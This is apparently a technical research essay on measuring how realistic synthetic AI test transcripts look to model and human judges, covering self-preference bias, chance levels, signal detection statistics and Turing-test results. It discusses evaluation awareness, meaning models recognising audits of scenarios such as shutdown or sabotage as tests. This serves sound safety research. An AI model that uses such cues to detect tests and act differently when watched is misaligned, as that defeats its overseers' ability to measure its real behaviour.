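Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how strongly a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse than a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's, also worse than the rival's, and asked again. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, but only 19 percentage points of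 that were specific to its own answers. GPT-4 favored other models' inferior news summaries more than its own. Most of the time, then, the judges were bad at grading questions they had got wrong, whoever had written the answer.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 everyday requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Twenty other models judged their own answers against equal answers from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models'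 answers and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek V3.2 chose its own answer in 57% of pairs against a baseline of 34%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%.

Yang and colleagues treat the subtraction as removing general tastes in style, but it does so only if the judge's own style is typical. If Sonnet 4.5 rated long answers higher but wrote short ones, it would score below its baseline even without any bias for or against its own work. Checking this requires holding the text fixed and changing the judge.

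Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges from four families of open-weight models favored their own family's answers. Every family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, though no model judged its own answers. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers gave a self-preference of 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, and an average of 6.7 points over the four families. Comparing how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the rest gave +16 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

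That average probably understates the preference. In 55% of pairs, the judges changed their verdict when the order was swapped, and each of those pairs counted as a draw. The preference was 21 points among the consistent pairs, but those are a selected group, so 21 points isn't a corrected estimate.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also held the text fixed, using answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments. The bias appeared when the judges didn't know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced it by about 8%. It therefore looks more like familiarity than recognition.

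Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity directly. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Including these probabilities in the statistical model reduced the family preference by 61%. Predictability may not cause the preference, though, because some third feature could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing.

Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programs when the comparison included only the quarter of programs they found most predictable. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own. Recognition could cause this, but the judge might also label outputs it likes as its own. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their models tended to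 attribute good writing to the GPT and Claude families.

An experiment without any model-written prose also fits the familiarity account. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then rate the sets. With controls for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and without two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. All the models chose from the same sentences, so a judge's familiarity with its own prose could not affect its ratings. Chae and colleagues instead see the result as evidence against familiarity, because each model's choices had a recognisable pattern.

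They also labelled sets as "your own selection" or as another model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points more than the other label did, whether or not it was true. In a second experiment, with research proposals, it raised the overall score but lowered the feasibility score. The label's effect therefore depends on what the judge rates, and nobody seems to have measured it for realism. Transcripts sometimes contain such a label, for example when the system prompt names the model.

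A taste shared by all models would matter more for realism tests than any of these preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyses an experiment in which five models wrote descriptions of products, papers and films, and the same five chose between human and model-written versions. Models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6) after accounting for the separate effects of writer and chooser. The shared taste was far larger, with every model picking GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the author declares a business interest in the question. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap with stories. Human readers rated the human and machine-written stories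 about equal in quality, while the model judge strongly favoured the machine-written ones.

If models also find such text more *real*, the bonus s is positive for every judge, and replacing one judge with another won't reveal it. But none of these studies tested judgments of authenticity, and a judge that has to find a fake may well treat the same polish as evidence of one.

### Preferences in realism judgments

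There is little direct evidence on self-preference in realism judgments. Kissane and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek v3.2 as the audited model because a judge might react to its own behaviour, for instance by reasoning that it would never do that in real use. The change had no notable effect with either model as judge.

DeepSeek and Sonnet 4.5 were the two models with strong and opposite tendencies in Yang and colleagues' study. DeepSeek favoured its own answers, while Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers over its own. If these tendencies had carried over, both judges would have favoured the DeepSeek audits. Neither did so to a notable degree, so a self-preference score from ordinary chat answers is probably a poor guide to realism judgments.

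The experiment was small, with ten audits per model on a single scenario. If the win rates of individual audits had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 9 points, and the experiment could easily miss a moderate preference. More importantly, Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in every audit, so it wrote the simulated user messages and tool results in both sets, and only the assistant's turns changed. The swap therefore provides little evidence about whether Sonnet 4.5 tends to judge its own simulated users as real, which is the kind of self-preference that would matter most.

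Other realism studies also leave the question open. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon used Claude models as auditor, target and judge, while the real conversations came from ChatGPT, so a preference for Claude's prose would have raised every win rate. Detecting this preference would have required a judge or an auditor from another model family. Souly and colleagues' comparison has a related problem, because most judges had to compare their own work with Sonnet 4.5's.

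There is better evidence for a preference about subject matter. Kissane and colleagues ran the realism test on pairs in which both transcripts were real, though the judge's prompt still said that one was synthetic. Any preference that survives swapping the order of these pairs must come from the content. Sonnet 4.5 picked harmful conversations as real least often and coding sessions most often, with conversations involving vulnerable users in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern more weakly.

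This fits the companion work on chat conversations, where the judge also treated harmful content in real transcripts as a sign of a test. This suspicion may be much weaker when nobody asks the model about realism. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, and the models mentioned a possible test in only about 1% of their responses.

Pairs of real transcripts can also be used to estimate the preference. Suppose that when a harmful real transcript is paired with an ordinary real one, the judge picks the harmful one 30% of the time. In the difference model, the harmful subject then lowers a transcript's evidence by √2 × z(0.70), or 0.74 units. If the judge picks harmful audits over the same ordinary transcripts 15% of the time, the measured distance is √2 × z(0.85), or 1.47. About half of that is due to the subject. Without the subject's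 effect, the distance would be 0.72, and the judge would pick the audits 30% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the subject makes real and synthetic transcripts seem less real to the judge by the same amount. A reference set of real transcripts on equally harmful subjects would make the correction unnecessary, but such transcripts are hard to find for scenarios like shutdown or sabotage. The correction is appropriate for measuring how well the auditor simulates users and tools, but not for estimating whether the target would suspect a test, because the target may react to the subject too.

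### Crossing judges with generators

A researcher can isolate self-preference in a realism test by having two models each generate synthetic transcripts from the same scenarios, then having each model judge both sets against the same real transcripts. In audits, the generator is the auditor, and the target should stay the same throughout.

Suppose each judge picks the real transcript in 60% of pairs when it wrote the synthetic one and in 75% when the other model did, with no position bias. The measured distances are √2 × z(0.60) = 0.36 and √2 × z(0.75) = 0.95. The difference, about 0.6, is the bonus each judge seems to give its own text.

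The 15-point difference for one judge could mean that its own transcripts were more convincing, but that can't explain why each judge is less accurate on a different set. Real results will rarely be so symmetrical. In the table, both judges give their own text a bonus of 0.6, but generator 2 is also more convincing by 0.6 and judge 1 is more sensitive by 0.5. Each cell shows the accuracy, with the measured distance in brackets.

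| | Transcripts from generator 1 | Transcripts from generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (same model as generator 1) | 86% (1.5) | 86% (1.5) |
| Judge 2 (same model as generator 2) | 87% (1.6) | 61% (0.4) |

Judge 1 looks impartial, and judge 2 seems to give itself a bonus of 1.2. Comparing the judges on the same transcripts, as Awuni and colleagues did, isn't enough here either. It gives 0.1 for generator 1 and 1.1 for generator 2. In their design, one family's win was another's loss, so every judge gave out the same total support. In a realism test, some judges are simply better at spotting fakes. The calculation has to use all four cells. If D₁₂ is the measured distance for judge 1 and generator 2, and so on, then:

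average bonus = ½(D₁₂ + D₂₁ − D₁₁ − D₂₂)

This gives ½(1.5 + 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.4) = 0.6. If the judges have position biases, each D should be calculated from the accuracies in both orders.

The estimate needs a lot of data. In the 60% and 75% example, 100 independent pairs per cell give a standard error of 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. Adding models may help more than adding pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* estimates that a study would have an 85% chance of detecting an own-text advantage of five percentage points with either five models and 3,000 trials per cell or eight models and 200 trials per cell.

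Even a precise estimate of the bonus leaves several explanations open, because the bonus is the net effect of familiarity and recognition. These should push it in opposite directions, so both could be present even when the estimate is zero. A researcher with access to token probabilities can test for each. Familiarity should raise the pass rate of more predictable transcripts from any model, while recognition should lower the pass rate specifically for the judge's own transcripts.

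A judge may also share the generator's blind spots. A model that doesn't know how a real program words its error messages will write them wrongly as auditor and accept them as judge. Its accuracy on its own transcripts then falls because it misses the evidence, not because it prefers its own writing. Roytburg and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, since most of the self-preference they examined turned out to be poor grading. One could adapt their control by giving the judge another model's transcripts with the same kinds of mistake.

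Any bonus that both judges give to all model-written text cancels in the formula, so the design can't detect it. The design also underestimates self-preference if the two models are closely related and each one's prose is familiar to the other. Because the formula gives an average, one judge's preference for its own text can cancel the other's bias against its own. Yang and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 would nearly cancel in this way. With three or more models from different families, the researcher can estimate a separate bonus for each judge.

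## What 50 percent means, and scores on either side of it

The *chance level* is the score expected from a judge whose answers carry no information about which item is authentic. It is 50% for both accuracy and the pass rate if exactly one item in each pair is authentic, the order is balanced, and the judge has to pick one.

If any of these conditions fails, chance is somewhere else. Suppose the authentic item comes first in a share q of the pairs, and an uninformed judge answers "first" with probability p. Then:

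accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If the real transcript comes first in half the pairs, a judge that can't tell the two apart will score 50% on average, however often it answers "first". If the real transcript comes first in 60% of pairs, a judge that always answers "first" scores 60% and one that always answers "second" scores 40%, though neither has used anything in the transcripts. When the order is balanced, an uninformed judge that answers "cannot tell" on 30% of pairs will on average be right on half of the rest, which is 35% of all pairs.

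The requirement that each pair contain exactly one authentic item is the hardest to guarantee. If a tenth of the transcripts in a deployment log are actually tests, a perfect judge can only guess on those pairs and will score 95% on average. For *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had students write German chat messages to serve as human text, but could not determine whether some of them had used AI tools.

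### Four ways to score 50 percent

Even when the conditions hold, very different judges can score 50%. In the table, an item's win rate is the share of authentic items it beats, with each pair shown in both orders. Control pairs contain a synthetic item so crude that any working judge should reject it.

| Cause of the 50% | Accuracy, authentic first | Accuracy, authentic second | Win rates of single synthetic items | Accuracy on control pairs |
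|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitivity to these items | 50% | 50% | Similar to those of real items | Near 100% if the judge works, near 50% if not |
| Always picks the second slot | 0% | 100% | All 50% | 50% |
| Some items always win, others always lose | 50% | 50% | Near 0% or near 100% | Near 100% |
| A content preference cancels the sensitivity | 50% | 50% | Similar to those of real items | Usually well above 50% |

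People usually take 50% to mean a d′ of 0. But d′ can be 0 because the synthetic items are very good or because the judge is very bad, and only control pairs distinguish the two. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) included such a control. In the test, a person exchanged messages with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which one was the human. One of the AIs was ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA passed as the human in only 23% of its games, so the interrogators could usually identify the human when the machine was bad enough.

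A control pair shows only whether a judge can detect whatever makes that pair easy. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was the most accurate at 89.4%, but it scored only 59% when the AI was ELIZA, which isn't a language model and so lacks the statistical traces GPTZero looks for. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right about ELIZA every time. A judge can also pass an easy control and fail on anything harder, so controls should cover several levels of difficulty. For safety tests, ordinary Petri audits could serve as a harder control than an obviously fake transcript.

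A judge that always picks the second slot is easy to spot by comparing its accuracy in the two orders. With single items, the equivalent is a judge that gives nearly everything the same label. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with recorded speech, nine models averaged 45% accuracy at labelling dialogues as human or machine. That average doesn't show that several models called most dialogues human, one leaned toward machine, and one was close to random guessing.

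Hager and colleagues' data contain a real example of a mixture. The people who had held the conversations were right in 54.6% of the 557 pairs, slightly better than guessing. That figure combines 68.5% for pairs in which the AI had no persona with 39.9% for pairs in which it was instructed to play an introverted student who knows internet culture.

A mixture matters a great deal for safety tests. If half of the test transcripts always pass as real and half never do, the average is 50%, but the target could recognise the half that never pass with near certainty. Splitting the results by scenario will reveal this if win rates differ between scenarios. Otherwise, the researcher can check the win rates of individual items, but must compare them with the win rates of real items, which also vary. In Lim and Neo's continuation audits, differences between the real sessions from which the audits started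 accounted for 92% of the variance in win rates, the target model for 0.3% and the scenario for 0.1%.

A content preference that cancels the judge's sensitivity is the hardest to detect. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1 because it detects inconsistent tool results, but it also gives synthetic transcripts a bonus, s, of 1 for their tidy prose. The measured distance is d′ − s, or 0, in both orders, so the judge scores 50%. If the control pairs have a d′ of 3 and the same bonus applies, the judge gets 92% of them right and passes the control. A researcher could reveal the preference by rewriting both transcripts in the same prose style. If that removed the bonus, accuracy would rise to 76%.

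### Scores below chance

Position bias moves accuracy towards 50% but never past it, as the section on pairs showed. The criterion has the same limit when the judge sees equal numbers of authentic and synthetic items, one at a time. Accuracy is then the average of H and 1 − F, so it falls below 50% only if F is greater than H, that is, if the judge accepts synthetic items more often than authentic ones. If the authentic curve lies above the synthetic one, no position of the criterion can make F greater than H.

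A judge with no information about which item is real scores 50% on average, so a lack of information can't explain accuracy reliably below chance. Accuracy that low means that the judge's evidence separates the two kinds of item but ranks them the wrong way round. Reversing the judge's answers would therefore give accuracy above chance.

The best-known below-chance scores come from *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which used 500 transcripts of an earlier Turing test, half with a human witness and half with an AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read one transcript at a time and said whether the witness was human. GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%. With 500 transcripts the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so bad luck isn't a plausible explanation for scores this far below 50%. Reversing all of GPT-4's verdicts would have made it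 right 63.6% of the time, almost matching the 64.8% scored by the people who had questioned the witnesses.

GPT-4 called 34.8% of the human witnesses human. Its overall accuracy implies that it also called about 62% of the AI witnesses human. This gives a d′ of z(0.348) − z(0.62), or −0.70. It called the most convincing AI witness, itself based on GPT-4, human 70.9% of the time. Both judges identified ELIZA correctly every time, so they had understood the task.

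Rathi and colleagues suggest that the models may lack representations fine-grained enough to distinguish their own output from the human text they imitate. That would explain a score near 50%, but not one of 36%. A better explanation is that the judges applied a consistent standard for what sounds human, and AI witnesses told to sound human met it better than real people did. A follow-up result suggests that the inversion was fragile. GPT-4's accuracy was 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts, but was not told whether they were right.

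Two judges can give nearly the same answers even when their evidence points in opposite directions. In pilot work, Laubrock had four commercial models judge short German chat messages with five versions of the prompt. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI with any version, so from their answers alone, all four seemed unable to detect them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the area under the ROC curve, based on confidence ratings, was between 0.69 and 0.90, so it ranked the messages well but had an extreme criterion. For GPT-5.4-mini the area was between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rank them in reverse, and moving its criterion would not have helped. Laubrock also finds this kind of reversal between a model's internal representations and its answers.

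Newer and larger models mostly do better. On Hager and colleagues' pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, compared with 48.3% for GPT-4 and 39.9% for GPT-3.5. The test only checks whether a judge is better than chance, so the reported p-value for GPT-3.5 is above 0.999, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of guessing. If the human conversation was in each slot equally often, GPT-3.5 was almost five standard errors below 50%, which is strong evidence of inverse ordering that a two-sided test would have shown.

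Below-chance scores also occur in realism tests, such as Souly and colleagues' comparison on everyday tasks. In these tests, they can look like very good news.

### More human than the humans

Accuracy below 50% means a pass rate above 50%. The clearest example comes from human interrogators. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, GPT-4.5 with the student persona passed as the human in 73% of 254 games (69% with undergraduates and 76% with paid online participants). In a later version with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 passed in 59% of its games.

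Jones and Bergen count the interrogators' 27% accuracy as passing the Turing test. It shows that people could not identify the human, but not that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from one. An accuracy of 27% gives a d′ of −0.86, which is as far from zero as the d′ for 73%. The interrogators responded to a real difference between the two witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Even some of ELIZA's successes fit this account. One interrogator picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen also point out that real people vary, so an AI could seem more human than most people, just as it could write better poems than most people. This is a reasonable defence of the word "pass", but it makes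 persuasiveness the criterion instead of indistinguishability.

Whether a score's direction from 50% matters, or only its distance, depends on the purpose. For someone worried about fraud, 73% is worse than 50%. For someone who wants synthetic transcripts that match real ones, 73% and 27% are equally far off. A model that consistently mistakes tests for real use might not change its behaviour in them today, but the transcripts still contain cues that a later model could learn to read correctly.

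### Chance for one judge is not chance for all

*Inverse Turing Bench* gave every judge the same 557 pairs, and accuracy ranged from 40% to 89%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 51.5% at low reasoning effort, so someone who had used only that judge would have concluded that the AI conversations were indistinguishable from human ones. Even comparisons between generators can depend on the judge. When Ahlqvist and colleagues swapped judges, the ranking of their individual methods changed.

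Pooling answers from many judges can show that they do better than chance as a group, even when each judge's score looks like guessing. If a person's true accuracy is 53%, a 40-item test has a standard error of 8 points, which is too large to distinguish that person from a guesser. With 67 such people and 2,680 answers, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which is small enough to detect the 3-point difference from chance.

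Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) ran an experiment of this size in *Human or Machine?*, which has the same title as the speech study but is unrelated to it. They collected game theory problems from university courses and had GPT-5 write others. Another model rewrote all of them in one style, so that evaluators would have to judge the content. The evaluators were 67 economics PhD students and undergraduates who had studied game theory, and each classified 40 problems as written by a human or a machine. Mean accuracy was 50.9%. The best evaluator scored 70% and the worst 30%, about the range expected if all 67 had guessed at random. But when Golub and colleagues pooled all 2,680 answers, they rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of problem came from the same distribution (p = 0.014).

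The pooled result is weaker than the p-value suggests. The p-value comes from shuffling the labels "human" and "GPT-5" thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled labels matched the answers at least as well as the true ones did. The shuffled labels gave an average accuracy of 48.8%, but each evaluator drew problems from a set that was half human, so a guesser should have scored 50%. The pooled accuracy of 50.9% is less than one standard error above 50%, which would make p about 0.18. The 48.8% average probably comes from combining three versions of the experiment that used the same human problems but different GPT-5 problems. None of the three versions rejects the null hypothesis on its own.

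The evidence for a signal is stronger in one subgroup. Of the 920 answers that evaluators gave with medium or high confidence after seeing a solution to the problem, 53.4% were right. Tested against 50%, this still gives a p-value of about 0.02, although it is one of several subgroups.

There is much better evidence that the two kinds of problem differ. Golub and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on nine features, such as the number of equations, and it correctly classified 67% to 70% of problems it had not seen. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Human-written problems had 2.27 words of solution per word of problem, while GPT-5's had 1.66 or 1.96, depending on the prompt. The experts scored near chance because they didn't use this difference, and a judge that used it would not have scored near chance.

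### More than two items

If a judge has to find one item among m, the chance level is 1/m, so 25% for four items and 10% for ten. For an unbiased judge under the equal-variance model:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. For each strength of evidence x that the odd item might have, the formula multiplies how likely that strength is by the probability that all the other items have weaker evidence. A judge with a d′ of 1 is right 76% of the time with two items, 55% with four and 34% with ten. The judge would therefore miss one synthetic transcript among ten 66% of the time, compared with 24% in pairs. Because these rates differ even when the judge and the transcripts are the same, rates from tests with different m are comparable only after conversion to d′.

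Before settling on pairs, Kissane and colleagues tried a test in which the judge had to find one evaluation transcript among many deployment transcripts. The test appealed to them because they could set its difficulty by changing the number of transcripts. They dropped it partly because long coding transcripts exceeded the judge's context window or used up the researchers' quota of requests.

The other reason was that the judge could pick the odd one out without knowing anything about evaluations, because the deployment transcripts came from narrow sources and resembled each other. In tests of sycophancy, for example, it mentioned that the audit was much longer than the other conversations. Length is a poor guide in general, since real conversations can be long and evaluations can be short. Using pairs removes this shortcut because neither item in a pair can be the odd one out, though the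 judge can still use a difference in length if it associates length with tests.

### Real items as the baseline

When a judge compares two real items from the same pool, each should win half of the time by symmetry. A study's real items may win more or less often than that against other real items, because there are few of them or because the judge is biased against their subject. Their win rate in those comparisons is then a better baseline than 50%.

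Lim and Neo measured this baseline in the continuation audits of November 2026. The continued sessions won 42% of the time, which is 8 points below 50% but only about 1 point below the 43% win rate of the real sessions they continue.

The 43% could easily be chance rather than a fault in the judge, because there were only ten source sessions. If they came from the same pool as the reference set and the judge ranked sessions consistently, each one's win rate could fall anywhere from 0 to 100% with equal probability. The average of ten would then have a standard error of about 9 points, which puts 43% within one standard error of 50%. The difference between a session and its continuation has a standard error of only 1.2 points, because the two share whatever makes that session look real or fake. When Lim and Neo cut each session and its continuation to the same number of turns, the sessions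 won 45% and the continuations 44%, so length wasn't hiding a difference.

The baseline also changes how to read the 29% win rate of the audits written from scratch. In terms of distance, these audits are √2 × z(0.71), or 0.78, below the reference set, and the real sessions are √2 × z(0.57), or 0.25, below it. The audits are therefore 0.53 below the real sessions, which corresponds to a win rate of 35%, instead of 29%, against real items with a true 50% baseline.

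Baselines matter even more when people judge items one at a time, because a general readiness to say "human" then raises every rate. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party test in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. The gap gives a d′ of 0.34, which is small but not zero, even though 54% on its own looks like chance.

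### Not different from 50 percent, or close to it

A result that is "not significantly different from 50%" may come from a small sample. With 100 comparisons, a synthetic set whose true pass rate is 40% has about an even chance of producing this result, and the chance is higher with fewer comparisons.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that passing their test means confirming a null hypothesis, and they cite ELIZA's poor results as evidence that the interrogators could tell humans from machines in principle. This is a good answer to the worry that everyone was guessing, but it doesn't make the estimates for other models more precise. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed in 32 of 76 games with online participants, which was not significantly below chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 51%, so the interrogators may have been right two-thirds of the time.

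To show that a pass rate is near 50%, a researcher must first choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points on either side. An *equivalence test* then uses two one-sided tests, one for the hypothesis that the true rate is 45% or less and one for the hypothesis that it is 55% or more. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can conclude that the rate lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

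With fewer than about 270 comparisons, the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin, whatever the result. To have an 80% chance of success when the true rate is exactly 50%, the researcher needs

n = ¼ × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05²

or about 860 independent comparisons. The ¼ is the variance of a single answer at 50%, and 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 comes from the 20% risk of failure, which splits into 10% on each side because the observed rate could be too high or too low. With 860 comparisons, the observed rate has to land between about 47.8% and 52.2%. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of comparisons.

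A result can be significantly different from 50% and still be close to it. If the true accuracy of Golub and colleagues' evaluators were 52%, a large enough sample would show both that they were not guessing and that their accuracy was within 5 points of 50%. Their 2,680 answers already show that it was within 5 points, with a 90% interval from about 49% to 52.5%. But this finding applies only to the judges who took part, and the classifier that Golub and colleagues used did far better on the same problems.

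The same test works with a real-item baseline in place of 50%. Lim and Neo's 95% interval for the difference between continued and real sessions, from −4.0 to +1.5 points, lies within a margin of 5 points. By that standard, they showed that the two kinds of session were equivalent for their judge, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

The figure of 860 applies to independent comparisons, and realism studies rarely have that many. If the judge compares every evaluation transcript with the same 25 deployment transcripts, one unusually convincing evaluation transcript affects 25 comparisons. Lim and Neo compared 90 continuations with 30 transcripts each, for 2,700 comparisons. Nearly all the variance lay between the ten original sessions, so they based their interval on ten values.

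## Judging one item compared with judging a pair

A researcher can ask a judge "Is this real?" about one item or "Which one is real?" about two. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that a judge may favour one answer when shown single items and one position when shown pairs. But signal detection theory assumes that the judge's underlying sensitivity is the same in both tasks, so a d′ measured with single items should predict accuracy on pairs.

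In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people saw one portrait at a time and pressed a button marked "REAL" or "AI". They were right 85% of the time. If they had no bias toward either answer, their d′ was 2.09, and they should be right 93% of the time when a real portrait appears next to an AI-generated one. A study that found 93% accuracy with pairs would therefore be consistent with this one.

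The evidence on this prediction is mixed for human observers. Lesmes and colleagues found close agreement between the formats, but Yeshurun and colleagues' data didn't fit the √2 rule. The evidence on language models that judge realism is very limited and comes from small samples.

### A judge that calls nearly everything real

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) describe 570 hours of synthetic meetings for testing software that takes meeting notes. To check how realistic the meetings were, they gave GPT-5.4 one full transcript at a time and asked whether it was real or synthetic. The test used 50 real transcripts from AMI, a public collection of recorded meetings, and 50 synthetic ones. GPT-5.4 called all 50 real transcripts real, but also 41 of the synthetic ones.

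All nine of the transcripts that GPT-5.4 called synthetic were synthetic. If its answers had carried no information, that would have happened about once in 760 experiments. Its accuracy across all 100 transcripts was 59%, which isn't significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

Porada and colleagues don't report a sensitivity, but the formulas for single items give one from their counts. The hit rate is 1, so it needs the log-linear correction. The corrected rates are 50.5/51, or 0.990, for real transcripts and 41.5/51, or 0.814, for synthetic ones. Their z-scores are 2.33 and 0.89, so d′ is 1.44 and c is −1.61. A judge with this d′ and a neutral criterion would be right on 76% of single transcripts. On pairs, the theory predicts Φ(1.44/√2), or about 85%.

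The large negative c quantifies what Porada and colleagues call a strong prior towards "real". According to the formula for the best criterion, GPT-5.4's criterion would be ideal if there were about ten real transcripts for every synthetic one. That ratio may be a reasonable expectation for a model given only a meeting transcript, but it was wrong for this test.

The 85% prediction is fragile because it depends on a cell with no errors and assumes equal variances. The table gives the prediction under other assumptions.

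| Assumption | Predicted accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|
| Equal variances, no errors on real transcripts | 85% |
| Equal variances, one error on real transcripts | 76% |
| Real transcripts have 1.3 times the variance | 88% |
| Synthetic transcripts have 1.3 times the variance | 81% |
| Nine synthetic transcripts have an obvious flaw, and the rest look just like real ones | 59% |

One different answer would have lowered the prediction by 9 points. The correction is only a guess at how often GPT-5.4 would reject a real transcript in a larger sample. If the true hit rate were 94%, the model would still accept all 50 real transcripts about one time in 20, and the prediction for pairs would be only 67%.

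The variance ratio of 1.3 comes from research on recognition memory, where people say whether they have seen an item before. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* reports that evidence usually varies more for old items than for new ones, by about this factor. A difference of that size would matter less than the missing errors, but nobody knows the ratio for meeting transcripts. The last row of the table shows an extreme case that fits the counts perfectly. The judge would recognise nine transcripts with certainty and guess about the other 41, for an accuracy of 18% plus half of 82%, or 59%.

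Having GPT-5.4 judge the same transcripts in pairs could settle the matter. Fifty pairs would be enough to distinguish 85% accuracy from 59%. Another test would use the same questions as before, but record the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "real" and "synthetic" when it answers, if the provider makes them available. Ranking all 100 transcripts by these probabilities would give a whole ROC curve instead of one point at its edge.

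Neither test would rule out that GPT-5.4 recognises the real meetings from its training data. Porada and colleagues note that current models may have been trained on transcripts from popular collections such as AMI. A model that recognised a meeting would label it real however realistic the synthetic ones were.

### People who judged the same material in pairs

Porada and colleagues ran a forced-choice study with 24 people who worked in meeting transcription. In each trial, the raters saw a real and a synthetic excerpt of equal length and had to pick the synthetic one. They were right in 213 of 378 trials (56.3%, d′ = 0.23). In 54 control trials, the synthetic excerpt came from a simpler method without the steps that make the transcripts more realistic. The raters were right in 43 of these (79.6%, d′ = 1.17), so they could detect synthetic excerpts when the flaws were obvious enough.

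The 56.3% does not disprove the prediction of 85%, because the judges were different and the raters saw only 150 to 300 words, while an average synthetic meeting has about 2,900. Longer transcripts give more evidence. If each stretch of text added the same amount of independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the length, so raters with a d′ of 0.23 on 225 words would reach about 0.8 on a full meeting and be right on 72% of pairs. Some flaws may also be visible only in the full transcript, such as the fact that no topic is ever raised and then dropped.

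The choice of judge also mattered when Porada and colleagues made the transcripts. Claude models wrote and revised each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the draft with a real excerpt and listed the signs that it was fake, for up to five rounds. In early runs, a single Claude model did all of this. It usually judged the draft indistinguishable from a real meeting in the first round, even when the draft still had tidy recaps and perfect handoffs between speakers. Gemini kept flagging such flaws. There are no figures for this comparison, but it fits the possibility raised earlier that a judge shares the blind spots of a generator from its own family. GPT-5.4 comes from neither family, so shared blind spots can't explain its 41 errors, but its criterion can.

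### A judge that does better with single transcripts

Menon's second experiment gave the opposite result. It used the same judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the same ten evaluations and ten WildChat conversations as the experiment on order. This time each judge also read the transcripts one at a time and rated each one three times, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real deployment). Menon averaged the ratings.

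For both judges, no evaluation transcript had a higher average rating than any deployment transcript, so the ratings predict a realism win rate of 0%. In pairs balanced for order, however, Sonnet 4.5 picked the evaluation transcript between 28% and 45% of the time, and Opus 4.5 between 4.4% and 7%.

Position bias explains only a small part of the gap. As calculated earlier, removing it would lower Sonnet 4.5's lowest rate from 28% to no lower than about 22%.

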